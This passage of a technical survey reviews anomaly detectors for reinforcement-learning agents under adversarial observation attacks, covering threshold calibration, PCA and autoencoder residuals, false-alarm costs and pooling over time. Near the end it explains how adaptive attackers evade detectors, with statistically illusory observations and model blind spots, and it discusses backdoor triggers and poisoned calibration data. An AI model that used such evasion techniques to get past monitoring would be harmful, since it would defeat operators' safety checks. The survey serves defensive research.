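Römer and colleagues describe a conformal band that follows the pattern. They use half of the calibration episodes to estimate the mean score μ(t) at each step *t*. For each episode in the other half, they compute the largest deviation from this mean,

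R = max_t |score(t) − μ(t)| / s(t)

where s(t) sets how wide the band should be at each step. If *q* is a high quantile of these values, the threshold is μ(t) + q·s(t). The band again limits the chance of an alarm anywhere in the episode, because R covers all its steps.

A simpler version sets a separate Gaussian threshold at each step. It is more sensitive but causes more false alarms, because it ignores how the chance of one adds up over an episode.

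Splitting the calibration data leaves fewer episodes for choosing the quantile. *ReAP* (2026), another failure detector for robots, uses 30% of the calibration episodes for the mean and 70% for the width. A band is also not always better than constant thresholds. In Huang and colleagues' tests, switching to a band lowered the wrist-camera detection rate from 95.6% to 87.5% and reduced false alarms from two episodes in 80 to none.

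### Fitting and thresholding on the same data

PCA finds the subspace that minimizes squared residuals on the data used to fit it. New clean data did not influence the fit, so its residuals are larger on average, and a threshold based on the fitting data is too low.

Uddin and colleagues set their threshold at the 99% quantile of the residuals of the same clean states they use to fit the subspace. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose the 20 directions they keep contain a strong signal and the other 140 contain Gaussian noise of equal variance. The average squared residual is then about 1 − (d + 1)/n times the noise on the fitting data and about 1 + (d + 1)/n times the noise on new data. For independent observations, this gives the following FPRs at a nominal 1%.

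| Clean observations used | Approximate FPR on new clean data |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.6% |
| 400 | 8% |
| 8 | 100% |

The last row does not depend on the approximation. A subspace with 20 dimensions can contain all eight states, so their residuals are all zero. The threshold is then also zero, and practically every new observation raises an alarm.

Uddin and colleagues' finding that *n* = 8 is enough to recover the agent's return is therefore weak evidence about the alarm. If the eight were whole episodes instead of single states, the middle row would apply, though the true FPR could be higher because consecutive observations share 19 of their 20 time steps. At the paper's default of 2,048 states, the bias is modest unless the states are so dependent that they carry much less information than 2,048 independent ones.

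Neural detectors can fit their training data much more closely than PCA can. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires separate data for fitting and calibration, but they reuse the same rollouts because this worked well in their experiments. One of their scores comes from a network trained for 250 epochs on at most 50 rollouts. On a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, this score alone had a balanced accuracy of only 0.55, and its correct alarms came after 2% of the episode on average. A threshold that is far too low could explain this pattern, although half of the test episodes also contained deliberately altered blocks. The full detector raises an alarm only when a second score agrees, which hides some of the problem.

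The usual remedy is to hold back a calibration set. *ReAP* uses its calibration episodes only after choosing the final model. This matters because using calibration scores to choose the number of PCA directions would also bias those scores. Each episode should go entirely into either the fitting set or the calibration set, since neighbouring frames are almost identical.

When clean episodes are scarce, *OGAM* offers an alternative that uses all of them. For each successful episode, it refits the monitor on the others and scores the one left out. Refitting takes little compute for PCA, but an autoencoder has to be trained once per episode. The standard conformal guarantee assumes one fixed scoring function, so *OGAM* also includes a test with a fixed split.

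### Testing the chi-square threshold

*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021), which first described the MDX detector, sets the threshold from the chi-square distribution with 50 degrees of freedom. It reports accuracy on half-clean test sets but not the false positive rate (FPR). Accuracy on such a set is 1 − (FPR + FNR)/2, where FNR is the share of missed attacks, so if the detector misses no attacks, the FPR is twice the error rate.

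In the racing game Enduro, with FGSM attacks and a nominal FPR of 5%, accuracy was 99.4% with the ordinary covariance estimate and 95.9% with the robust one. The actual FPRs were at most 1.2% and 8.2%, which are the rates if every error was a false alarm. The robust detector's accuracy was also 95.9% against a larger FGSM perturbation, strong random noise and images from two other games. Most likely, it detected every anomalous input in all these tests and wrongly flagged the same clean frames each time.

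More detailed results for the same attack, in which the robust figure at 5% is slightly different, show how little the nominal rate matters.

| Nominal FPR | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: implied FPR | Robust: accuracy | Robust: implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 1.0% | 96.5% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 99.3% | 1.4% | 95.8% | 8.4% |

If the chi-square distribution were correct, 9% of clean frames would fall between the thresholds for 1% and 10%. With the robust estimate, only about 1.4% did. Most clean frames seem to lie well below all three thresholds, while a small group lies far above them. The frames in this group are probably the unusual ones that the robust estimate leaves out, which would explain its higher FPR.

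The theory behind the threshold also contains an error. The detector computes a frame's distance to each action's Gaussian and keeps the smallest. Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance to one fixed Gaussian follows the chi-square distribution, then state that the smallest distance does too. But the smallest distance is sometimes less than the distance to the Gaussian of the frame's own action, and never greater, so it does not follow the same distribution.

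For example, a single feature might have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1 when the car brakes and +1 when it accelerates. A 5% threshold is 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, so a braking value above 0.96 is too far from the braking mean. But values between 0.96 and 2.96 raise no alarm because they are close enough to the acceleration mean. This removes nearly all the false alarms on that side, and the FPR falls from 5% to 2.5%. The effect is negligible when the actions' clusters are far apart. Overlap between clusters lowers the FPR, so it could help explain the 1.2% but not the 8.2%.

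Estimating the covariance from too little data has the opposite effect and raises the FPR. If an action has only 100 clean observations, the average squared distance of a new clean observation over 50 components is about 104 instead of 50. About nine in ten clean observations would then exceed the 5% threshold of 67.5 for that action. With 5,000 observations, the FPR would be about 6%. A conformal threshold on held-out frames would correct for both effects and for heavy tails, because it is based on the detector's actual distances.

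### Conformal detection with autoencoders

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) applies conformal methods to a variational autoencoder (VAE). In the main experiment, a neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a reinforcement-learning controller brakes. The experiment used 8,160 images for training and a separate 2,040 for calibration. The detector was meant to detect rain heavier than any in the training data, not attacks.

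For each image, they compute a p-value, the share of calibration scores at least as large as the image's score, and raise an alarm if it is below α. This rule is almost the same as the conformal threshold, but their formula leaves out the correction for the new observation. With 127 calibration images, as in their second experiment, a clean image would raise an alarm at p < 1% with probability 2/128, or about 1.6%.

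Single p-values caused too many false alarms, so they combine several. The VAE produces *N* random reconstructions of each image, with p-values p₁ to p_N, and the detector computes

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε

This number is large when many of the p-values are small. If they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average of M is 1, so the probability that M exceeds 2,000 is at most 1 in 2,000.

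All the reconstructions are sampled from the same image, so if the VAE reconstructs a clean image badly, they will all tend to have large errors. A speed-limit sign caused this in one of Cai and Koutsoukos's clean episodes. The p-values are therefore not independent, although Cai and Koutsoukos argue that they are because the reconstructions are separate random samples. If the ten reconstructions of each image have nearly the same error, that error will be among the largest 5% of clean errors for one clean image in 20. All ten p-values are then 0.05 or less, and M is at least about 2,100.

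The final detector adds up the logarithm of M over time, subtracting a constant at each step, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the constant and the threshold by searching for settings with a short detection delay, and they don't mention using separate episodes for this search. The conformal guarantee does not cover these choices. Depending on the settings, the detector raised false alarms in 0 to 2 of 108 episodes with ordinary weather. It detected all 92 episodes with heavier rain, with an average delay of no more than a second. Zero false alarms in 108 episodes is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.7%.

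Their second experiment did involve attacks, in which black lines were painted on the road to mislead a car trained on recordings of human driving. The detector caught all 105 attacks, but they report no false positive rate. They also split 633 images at random into training and calibration sets, so near-copies of training images probably ended up in the calibration set and made the threshold too low.

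*CODiT* (2022) combines the p-values of several conformal detectors for time series using Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. Its guarantee on false detections depends on the p-values being independent.

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) train five conditional VAEs to reconstruct the next state given the current one, and use them to detect changes in the environment such as altered gravity. They say their threshold guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ. No threshold based only on clean scores can guarantee this, because a change that leaves the reconstruction error the same will raise alarms only as often as clean data does.

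Prashant and colleagues' algorithm sets the threshold at the δ quantile of the clean errors and raises an alarm if the errors from all five VAEs are at or above it. If this rule is taken literally, with δ = 5%, a single VAE would flag 95% of clean transitions. Requiring all five to agree would lower the rate to 77% if their errors were independent, and would lower it less if the errors rose and fell together. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate means a high false positive rate. They report only areas under the ROC curve, between 0.76 and 0.88 overall, which do not test the threshold. Their calibration scores also come from consecutive steps, so even a bound on false positives would be uncertain.

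### Attacks in the calibration data

Contaminated calibration data can set a quantile threshold too high, even if the score perfectly separates attacked observations from clean ones. Suppose an attacker has altered 10% of the calibration observations, and each of these scores higher than every clean one. The 99% quantile then lies among the attacked scores, and the detector will miss 90% of similar attacks. If only 0.5% of the observations are altered, the quantile lies among the clean scores, and the detector catches every such attack. The share of contaminated data therefore has to stay below α (1% here).

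A chi-square threshold does not have this problem, but contamination still distorts the mean and covariance. Suppose a share *p* of the data comes from attacks that all shift the features by the same vector. The shift increases the estimated variance in its own direction, so even a very large shift can add at most (1 − p)/p to the squared Mahalanobis distance. This limit is 99 if *p* is 1%, but only 9 if it is 10%. With 50 components, the average squared distance for clean data is 50 and the 5% threshold is 67.5, so an extra 9 is usually not enough to trigger an alarm.

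Zhang and colleagues' results follow this pattern. In Enduro, the ordinary detector's accuracy on FGSM attacks was 99.5% with 1% contamination but fell to 70.5% with 10%, so the detector missed up to 59% of the attacks. The table shows accuracy in all six games at a nominal FPR of 5% and ε = 0.01.

| Game | Ordinary, clean data | Ordinary, 10% attacked | Robust, clean data | Robust, 10% attacked |
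|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 95.1% | 82.3% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Asterix | 89.6% | 71.8% | 93.5% | 92.1% |
| Space Invaders | 97.9% | 81.5% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Enduro | 99.4% | 70.5% | 96.1% | 97.6% |
| Fishing Derby | 99.7% | 77.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Tutankham | 98.4% | 58.7% | 95.3% | 95.6% |

The robust estimate leaves out most of the attacked frames, so contamination hardly affects it here. But when frames from Asterix made up 1% of the calibration data for Breakout, the robust detector's accuracy at recognising such frames fell from 87.9% to 48.3%, slightly worse than guessing.

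PCA is vulnerable to contaminated data because it keeps the directions with the most variance, and a large trigger adds variance. When Uddin and colleagues fitted the subspace to data with 10% contamination, the share of lost return that projection recovered against BadRL's full trigger fell from 99.9% to 0%. They explain that the contaminated subspace included the trigger's directions, so projection no longer removed them.

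Their other results are harder to explain this way. When they confined the triggers to directions outside the clean subspace, contamination made no difference and recovery stayed at 100% for all four attacks. Yet the average angle between the clean and contaminated subspaces was about 79°, more than the roughly 72° expected between two random subspaces of that size. A projection this different from the original should discard most of the normal signal. Recovery may have stayed high only because the same action is nearly always right in this task. Against Q-Incept's full trigger, contamination raised recovery from 0% to 33%. The comparison doesn't include alarm rates, so we don't know how well the detector would work after contamination.

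### When the policy or the environment changes

A threshold is valid only for data like the calibration data. If the policy changes, the agent visits different states, which changes the distribution of observations. A detector that uses the policy network's features is affected more directly, because retraining changes what the features mean.

The calibration data should also come from the policy that will be deployed. Huang and colleagues compared episodes of human experts controlling the surgical robot with successful episodes of the policy trained on them. The policy's scores varied less, and their medians were 2% to 8% lower. A threshold based on the experts' episodes would probably have been too high for the policy and missed more failures.

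Zhang and colleagues also ran their detector while the agent was still learning. They re-estimated the Gaussians from a moving window of recent data and updated the PCA every few hundred iterations. The first half of training had no outliers, so the detector's early estimates came from clean data. After that, each update used only data that the detector had classified as clean.

This kind of self-selection can gradually tighten a threshold. Suppose a defender sets it at the 95% quantile of clean scores, then repeatedly resets it at the 95% quantile of new data that the current threshold accepts. The second threshold is at about the 90% quantile of all clean scores, and the tenth is at about the 60% quantile, with an FPR of about 40%. Keeping all the new data would avoid this but let attacked observations in. Zhang and colleagues add a second detector, fitted to the rejected data, to check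 the first one's decisions. If the two disagree, the method labels the observation at random. In Breakout, the second detector improved accuracy considerably with the ordinary covariance estimate, but not with the robust one.

The environment can change as well. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robots on tasks absent from the calibration data, acknowledges that the conformal guarantee assumes exchangeable episodes. It still uses the thresholds, on the evidence that successful episodes had similar scores on familiar and new tasks. It also averages its main results over α values of 15%, 20% and 25%, which are loose false-alarm targets.

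Harmless changes in conditions can cause many false alarms in an attack detector. Cai and Koutsoukos counted the alarms in all 92 episodes with heavy rain as correct because they aimed to detect unfamiliar conditions. Nobody had tampered with the camera in those episodes, so every alarm would have been false if the aim had been to detect attacks. The defender would need clean rollouts in heavy rain to recalibrate, and probably to refit the VAE too. Raising the threshold alone could stop the false alarms, but it would also let through any attack that raises the score less than rain does.

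## False alarms, missed attacks and what they cost

A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. How steep this tradeoff is depends on how far the attack shifts the scores. In the car with three readings, the signed clean residual is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1. Raising the GPS speed alone shifts it by 0.300, and pushing the two speeds apart shifts it by 0.424. The table shows how many of these attacks the PCA detector misses at four thresholds.

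| FPR | Threshold | FNR, GPS speed raised | FNR, speeds pushed apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.164 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.196 | 15% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.258 | 34% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.329 | 61% | 17% |

The best row depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common attacks are. Suppose the attacker raises only the GPS speed, and a missed attack does as much harm as 100 false alarms. If the attacker alters one observation in a hundred, errors do the least harm at an FPR of 10%. Per 1,000 observations, they do as much harm as 187 false alarms, compared with 346 at an FPR of 1%. If the attacker alters only one observation in a thousand, errors do less harm at 1% than at 10%, equivalent to 44 false alarms rather than 109.

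*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to detect falsified traffic data. The agent loses reward for every vehicle still on the road and a fixed amount for each false alarm.

### The same threshold against different attacks

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by fixing the FPR and reporting the FNR at that rate. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, do this for seven Atari games at an FPR of 1%. Their score measures how the loss curves around an observation, without using PCA or an autoencoder. To compute it, they take a small step in the direction that makes the policy's preferred action less likely, then compare the actual change in the loss with the change predicted from the gradient. The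 difference tends to be higher for attacked observations than for clean ones.

In Robotank, at the same FPR, this detector missed 0.1% of FGSM attacks but 29% of attacks by the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest perturbation that still changes the action. An older detector, designed for image classifiers, missed 9% of the FGSM attacks and 97% of the Carlini–Wagner attacks in the same game. In Seaquest, the older detector flagged only 0.4% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, a lower rate than the 1% of clean observations it flagged. An FNR measured with FGSM alone can therefore greatly underestimate how often a detector misses other attacks.

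Reporting the share of attacks caught is even less informative when no FPR is given. In *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2024) sort clean transitions (state, action, next state and reward) into up to 1,024 clusters. Their detector raises an alarm if a new transition is too far from the nearest cluster centre. It caught 61% to 80% of the attacks in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, and 83% to 100% in Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm.

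The threshold for each cluster in this test was the average distance of its clean transitions from the centre. If those distances are spread symmetrically, half of all clean transitions exceed the threshold. Catching 61% of attacks would then be only slightly better than flagging half of all transitions at random. Majadas and colleagues also provide better evidence by plotting ROC curves, which show the share of attacks caught at every false positive rate. With 1,024 clusters, the area under the curve was above 0.8 in a grid world and in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, but lower for some attacks in the other two tasks.

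### The reported results side by side

The table lists these results alongside those for PCA and autoencoders. It also includes AD³, a detector that monitors the agent's actions, from *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021). "Any" in the fifth column means the measure does not depend on the share of attacked steps.

| Study | Attack | Detector's input | Measure | Share of steps attacked | Result |
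|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues | Backdoor trigger, off-subspace part only | 160 telemetry readings | AUROC of PCA residual | Any | 0.98–1.00 |
| Uddin and colleagues | Backdoor trigger in full, three attacks | 160 telemetry readings | AUROC of PCA residual | Any | 0.52–0.62 |
| Pintor and colleagues | PGD, length 3.0 | 512 policy features | AUROC of PyOD's PCA score | Any | 1.00 |
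| Zhang and colleagues (MDX) | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | Policy features reduced by PCA | Accuracy, ordinary covariance | Half | 89.6–99.7% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Four attacks, ε = 0.075–0.15 | 11–376 robot readings | F1 and FNR of recurrent VAE | Not reported | F1 at least 0.82, FNR below 4% |
| Lin and colleagues | FGSM and two others, ε = 0.003 | Game frames and actions | Precision–recall curves | Half | Above an autoencoder's in five games |
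| Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen | FGSM | Game frames | FNR at 1% FPR | Any | 0–0.6% |
| Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen | Carlini–Wagner | Game frames | FNR at 1% FPR | Any | 1–29% |
| Majadas and colleagues | Noise added to the state | Transitions | Share of attacks caught | Varies | 61–100% |
| Tekgul and colleagues | FGSM and universal perturbations, ε = 0.01 | Actions | Precision and recall per episode | Nearly all | 0.2–1.0 for both |

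Few of these rows can be compared, because accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on the share of steps attacked. For example, an F1 of 0.94 with an FNR of 4% implies a precision of 92%. That precision means an FPR of 8% if half of the steps are attacked, but only 0.9% if one in ten is. In the MDX row, half of the steps are attacked, so an accuracy of 89.6% implies that the FPR and FNR add up to 20.8%, but the FPR alone can't be calculated from it.

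The AUROCs come from very different attacks. The score of 1.00 on policy features was against a perturbation that can move every reading by two thirds of its range, while the scores near 1.00 on telemetry were against triggers that the experimenters had confined to the directions the detector measures. Neither result predicts how well a PCA residual would detect a small gradient-based perturbation.

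Rates per step and per episode also differ. In 40-step episodes under constant attack, a detector with an FNR of 90% per step would still have a recall of 98.5% per episode if its misses were independent, because a single alarm is enough to detect an attacked episode.

The FNR also depends on what counts as an attack. Lin and colleagues count an attacked step as positive only if the perturbation changed the agent's action. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 steps and changes the action in 600 of them. The detector raises an alarm on 570 of those 600 and on 160 of the other 400. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, the detector missed 30 of 600 attacks, so the FNR is 5%. If every altered step counts as an attack, it missed 270 of 1,000, and the FNR is 27%.

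Lin and colleagues expected the opposite effect, that counting unsuccessful attacks could make a detector look unreasonably good. This can happen when a detector picks up the perturbation itself, because failed attacks may be at least as easy to detect as successful ones. Their own score compares action probabilities, so it will tend to be low when an attack fails to change the action. Missing such an attack does little immediate harm, but an operator monitoring for sensor tampering would still want to know about it.

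### Error rates and rewards on simulated robots

Xiong and colleagues tested their recurrent autoencoder on five simulated robots, with two policies for each robot and four attacks on each policy. They also used two of the attacks to train the denoiser. In the third attack, a second trained policy chooses harmful perturbations. In the fourth, a planner picks harmful actions and perturbs the observations until the robot performs them.

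Without an attack, every detector classified at least 95% of observations correctly, so the false positive rate was at most about 5%. Under attack, the false negative rate was below 4% for every combination, and the F1 score was above 0.94 for all but two. Those two had F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.88, with false negative rates of 0% and 1%. Both were for Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a policy trained by PPO.

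False alarms must account for the low F1 scores. If a detector catches every attack, F1 = 2P/(1 + P), where P is the precision, so

P = F1/(2 − F1) = 0.82/1.18 ≈ 0.69

About three alarms in ten were false. For the other case, with a false negative rate of 0.01, the same calculation gives a precision of about 79%, meaning about two alarms in ten were false.

A precision of 69% could correspond to very different false positive rates (FPRs), because Xiong and colleagues do not report how many steps they attacked. Their attacker acts only when the policy's estimate of future reward is low, for instance when a robot is about to fall. They tuned this rule to do the most damage with the fewest perturbations. If the FPR stayed at 5% during the attack, the attacker must have altered about a tenth of the steps. If the attacker altered half of them, the FPR must have risen to about 44%.

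A low false positive rate on attack-free runs does not guarantee a low rate between attacks. Majadas and colleagues found that an attack can push an agent into states it never visited in clean runs, where genuine transitions look abnormal even after the attack has stopped. They count these alarms as false, though an operator might find them useful. A recurrent detector also carries its summary of altered observations into the next clean step, which could cause more false alarms.

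The rewards show how much the alarms and repairs were worth. The attackers in this table did not know about the defence.

| Robot and policy | Attack | No attack, with defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | Largest change of action | 8,935 | 1,770 | 8,946 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | Planner | 5,438 | 420 | 5,125 |
| Hopper, TD3 | Trained attacker | 3,506 | 267 | 2,814 |
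| Walker2d, PPO | Trained attacker | 3,980 | −38 | 1,393 |
| Ant, PPO | Lowest estimated future reward | 5,538 | −157 | 1,042 |

In the last two rows, the robots lost most of their reward even with the defence, although the detectors missed fewer than 4% of the attacked observations. The denoiser is the likely cause, since an alarm helps only if the repaired observation is good enough to act on. Hopper's PPO policy, by contrast, kept most of its reward despite many false alarms. Under the attack detected with an F1 of 0.82, it scored 2,615 with the defence and 271 without it, compared with 3,201 when there was no attack.

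Across the ten policies, the defence kept 91% to 100% of the original reward without an attack. Xiong and colleagues compared it with policies that other researchers had trained against an attacker. The detector and denoiser earned a higher average reward under attack in six of ten comparisons and a higher worst-case reward in five.

### Rare attacks

Tests usually contain many attacks, but most real agents will rarely or never face one. The table shows how a detector with an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 5% performs as attacks become rarer.

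| Share of steps attacked | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 99% | 0.97 |
| One in ten | 91% | 0.93 |
| One in a hundred | 49% | 0.65 |
| One in a thousand | 9% | 0.16 |

The detector has the same error rates in every row. Over a million steps at the lowest attack rate, it catches 950 of 1,000 attacks but also raises 9,990 false alarms. For nine in ten alarms to be genuine at that attack rate, the defender would have to lower the false positive rate to about 0.01% without missing more attacks.

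Such a low FPR is also hard to verify. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent clean observations, the defender can be 95% confident only that its FPR is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 clean observations if they are independent, and more if neighbouring steps resemble each other. The 1,000 clean test samples of Pintor and colleagues could only show that the FPR is below about 0.3%.

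### From false alarms to interrupted drives

In their crash test, Pintor and colleagues set the detector, a one-class support vector machine that learns a boundary around clean policy features, to a false positive rate of 10%. They measured how often the car crashed over 1,000 episodes for each attack and perturbation size. When the detector raised an alarm, they ended the episode to represent the car pulling over into the emergency lane. They conclude from the plot of crash rates that the detector prevents the crashes the attacks cause.

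Ending an episode prevents any later crash, whatever caused the alarm. Suppose a detector ignored its input and raised an alarm at random on 10% of steps. It would stop 65% of drives within ten steps and 88% within 20, so it would prevent most crashes that would have happened after that. The test doesn't compare the real detector with a random one, and it includes normal driving only without the detector. The near-perfect AUROCs suggest that the real detector does much better than chance, at least against the largest perturbations, but the fall in crash rates is weak evidence of this by itself.

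Its false alarms would be a serious problem on the road. At this FPR, 98.5% of clean 40-step drives would have at least one false alarm if steps were independent, but correlation between steps can lower this figure a great deal. If false alarms always came in fixed blocks of five steps, each drive would have eight independent chances of a false alarm, and the figure would be 57%. If the detector flagged either every step of a drive or none, it would be 10%. If steps were independent, the FPR per step would have to be about 0.025% for at most 1% of clean drives to have a false alarm.

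### What a false alarm costs

**Stopping** is the most disruptive response, because one false alarm ends the drive. Majadas and colleagues' detector also halts the agent at the first alarm. Stopping has a drawback even when the alarm is correct. One of Pintor and colleagues' attacks makes the car brake to a standstill in its lane, and the detector's response also stops the car, though in a safer place.

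Tekgul and colleagues suspend the episode after an alarm, which is more practical in a game than in driving. They count a suspended game of Pong as not lost, so AD³ reduced the share of lost games from 100% to zero against five attacks. A detector that suspended every game would also reach zero, so the result is informative only alongside AD³'s precision, which was perfect in Pong.

Replacing the observation makes a false alarm much less harmful, because the agent continues to act. With Xiong and colleagues' denoiser, a false alarm gives the agent one slightly inaccurate observation, but the effects can last longer than one step. The TD3 policy on HalfCheetah lost 9% of its reward in attack-free runs, while the detector flagged at most about 5% of the steps. Each false alarm therefore reduced the total reward by roughly two steps' worth or more, unless the difference is partly random variation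 between runs. The loss on Ant was only 0% to 3%, compared with 12% for Luu and colleagues' always-on denoiser, although they used a different policy and denoiser.

Lin and colleagues' agent acts on the predicted frame after an alarm. In their tests, it kept much of its reward even when the attacker altered a large share of the steps, whereas an agent that responded to alarms with random actions did not. A false alarm then exposes the agent only to the error in one prediction, which may be harmless in a predictable game.

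Tekgul and colleagues rebuilt this defence and measured its effect on game scores. Without an attack, it left the Pong score unchanged at 21 and lowered the Freeway score from 34 to 32. It restored the scores almost completely against FGSM in both games, but did much worse against universal perturbations, which an attacker computes once in advance and adds to every observation. Under one of these, the Pong score stayed at −21, the lowest possible, with or without the defence. It is unclear from the scores whether the detector missed the attack or the predicted frames were too poor to act on.

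Uddin and colleagues project the observation at every step, whether or not there is an alarm. A false alarm therefore only takes up the operator's attention, although operators who receive many may start to ignore alarms. The detail lost in projection hurts the agent on every clean observation, and raising the alarm threshold does not reduce that harm.

### Pooling scores over time

An attack usually lasts more than one step, so a detector can combine several scores before raising an alarm. The simplest rule requires several high scores in a row, as Yu and colleagues' backdoor defence does. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, requiring three in a row reduces the share of 40-step drives interrupted by false alarms from 98.5% to about 3%. With an FNR of 5%, the detector would still catch 86% of continuous attacks within their first three steps.

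Averaging scores over several steps can reveal attacks that are too weak to detect in a single step. Suppose clean scores are Gaussian and an attack raises each score by one standard deviation. At an FPR of 1%, a detector that looks at one step misses 91% of attacked steps. The average of 25 independent scores has a fifth of the standard deviation, so the same attack shifts it by five standard deviations, and a detector that uses the average misses 0.4% of attacked 25-step windows at the same FPR.

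This gain depends on the noise being independent. If the correlation between clean scores is 0.9 for neighbouring steps and decays geometrically with distance, 25 steps carry about as much information as two independent ones, and the FNR is about 82%. Pooling also delays the alarm and helps little against occasional attacks. If the attacker alters only five of the 25 steps, the average score shifts by one standard deviation of the average, and the FNR returns to 91% even with independent noise.

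Averaging scores does not help if the attack leaves every individual score unchanged. Majadas and colleagues illustrate this with a 3-by-3 maze in which the attacker reports a different square whenever the agent enters a certain one. Both squares are familiar, so a detector that checks single states misses the attack, but one that checks transitions catches it because the reported move is impossible. DEXTER, a detector by Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, also uses the order of observations. It treats them as time series, extracts features and passes these to an ensemble of isolation forests. It detected anomalies more reliably than existing detectors did, but these anomalies were unfamiliar conditions rather than attacks.

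AD³ pools evidence over a whole episode and uses only the agent's actions, not its observations. From 12 clean episodes, it learns the probability of each action given the previous one. During a new episode, it estimates the same probabilities and measures their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the learned ones. If an agent with two actions normally follows "up" with another "up" 80% of the time but does so only 50% of the time under attack, the divergence for "up" is about 0.2.

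The same divergence can occur by chance early in a clean episode, when the agent has chosen "up" only four times and repeated it twice. AD³ therefore ignores the first 60 to 400 steps. It sets its threshold at a high percentile of the divergences from another 24 clean episodes. It raises an alarm only if the divergence is high enough during a further window of 40 to 200 steps.

Tekgul and colleagues tested AD³ on three games, with three agents per game and five attacks, at ε = 0.01. In Pong, precision and recall were perfect for all 15 combinations of agent and attack. In Freeway, they were perfect for 12, and recall was 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in the other three. AD³ did worse in Breakout, where, for one agent, precision was 0.7 against four attacks, and both precision and recall were 0.2 against the fifth.

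Each figure comes from only ten episodes, so a detector with perfect measured recall could still miss up to about a quarter of attacked episodes. A search also picked the settings with the best F1 for each game and agent, which requires attacked episodes and probably makes the results optimistic.

These failures occur because AD³ needs many steps to collect reliable statistics. An attacked game of Breakout can end after 112 steps. In Pong, at 15 decisions a second, the initial 400 steps and the 200-step window together last 40 seconds, which would be a long time for a car to drive under attack. Wu and colleagues also warn that detectors based on action sequences can raise many false alarms in short tasks and are less sensitive to infrequent or targeted attacks.

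In the Freeway episodes where AD³ had low recall, the attacks changed as few as 20% to 30% of the agent's actions and the agent still earned a high return, so the missed attacks were relatively harmless. A PCA residual has no similar tendency to miss mainly the less harmful attacks, because its score depends on where the perturbation lies relative to the clean subspace, not on how the agent responds.

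## Attackers who know the detector

Almost all the detection rates so far were measured against attackers who targeted only the policy. An adaptive attacker looks for a false observation that changes the agent's action without triggering the detector.

### Familiar but false

A detector fitted to clean rollouts measures how closely an observation resembles those in the rollouts, not whether it is true. Suppose the vehicle in front of our car is 5 metres away, but an attacker changes the distance reading to 30 metres and leaves both speed readings alone. The car has often driven 30 metres behind another vehicle, so the false observation gets an ordinary score and the car does not brake. Even a perfect model of the clean data would miss this attack.

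Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) state this limit in general terms in *Illusory Attacks*. A detector can use only the data it receives, so if attacked observations have exactly the same distribution as clean ones, it raises alarms equally often on both. A detector with an FPR of 1% then has an FNR of 99%. The same holds for a detector that uses whole histories of observations and actions, if attacked and clean histories have exactly the same distribution.

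Small differences between the two distributions help a detector only a little. We can calculate the limit from an inequality that Franzmeyer and colleagues use. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the attacked histories from the clean ones is 0.01, no test with an FPR of 1% can detect more than about 3% of attacks. At a divergence of 0.1, the limit is about 13%.

But matching the clean distribution restricts the attacker. In their toy example, an episode starts in state A a third of the time and in state B otherwise, and the agent has to choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state lowers the expected return from 1 to 0. But the agent then observes A in two thirds of episodes, which makes the attack detectable over time. To keep the proportions right, the attacker can lie every time in A but only half the time in B. This undetectable attack still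 lowers the expected return to 1/6.

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that realistic false images can have lower reconstruction errors than those from earlier attacks and still cut an agent's reward by more than half.

### Blind spots that a better model would remove

Other attacks are missed because of the choice of model. For example, Bouman and Heskes found points far outside the clean data that had almost no reconstruction error. The choice of model is the cause if a detector using the exact distribution of clean observations would catch the attack.

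Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, looked for blind spots in a PCA detector on a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. The system behind the detector predicted the condition of four components, such as the pump, without using reinforcement learning. At a false positive rate of 3.18%, the detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel.

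They then considered attackers who control one to four channels. For 64.7% of the combinations of channels and predictions, such an attacker could change the prediction while leaving the residual unchanged, to a first approximation. This detector's residual had only eight coordinates. With all 85, no combination had a complete blind spot, so these blind spots came from the model, though a change can still be too small to set off the alarm. Random changes rarely line up with a blind spot, so the high detection rate for random corruption did not reveal the problem.

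### Xiong and colleagues attack their own defence

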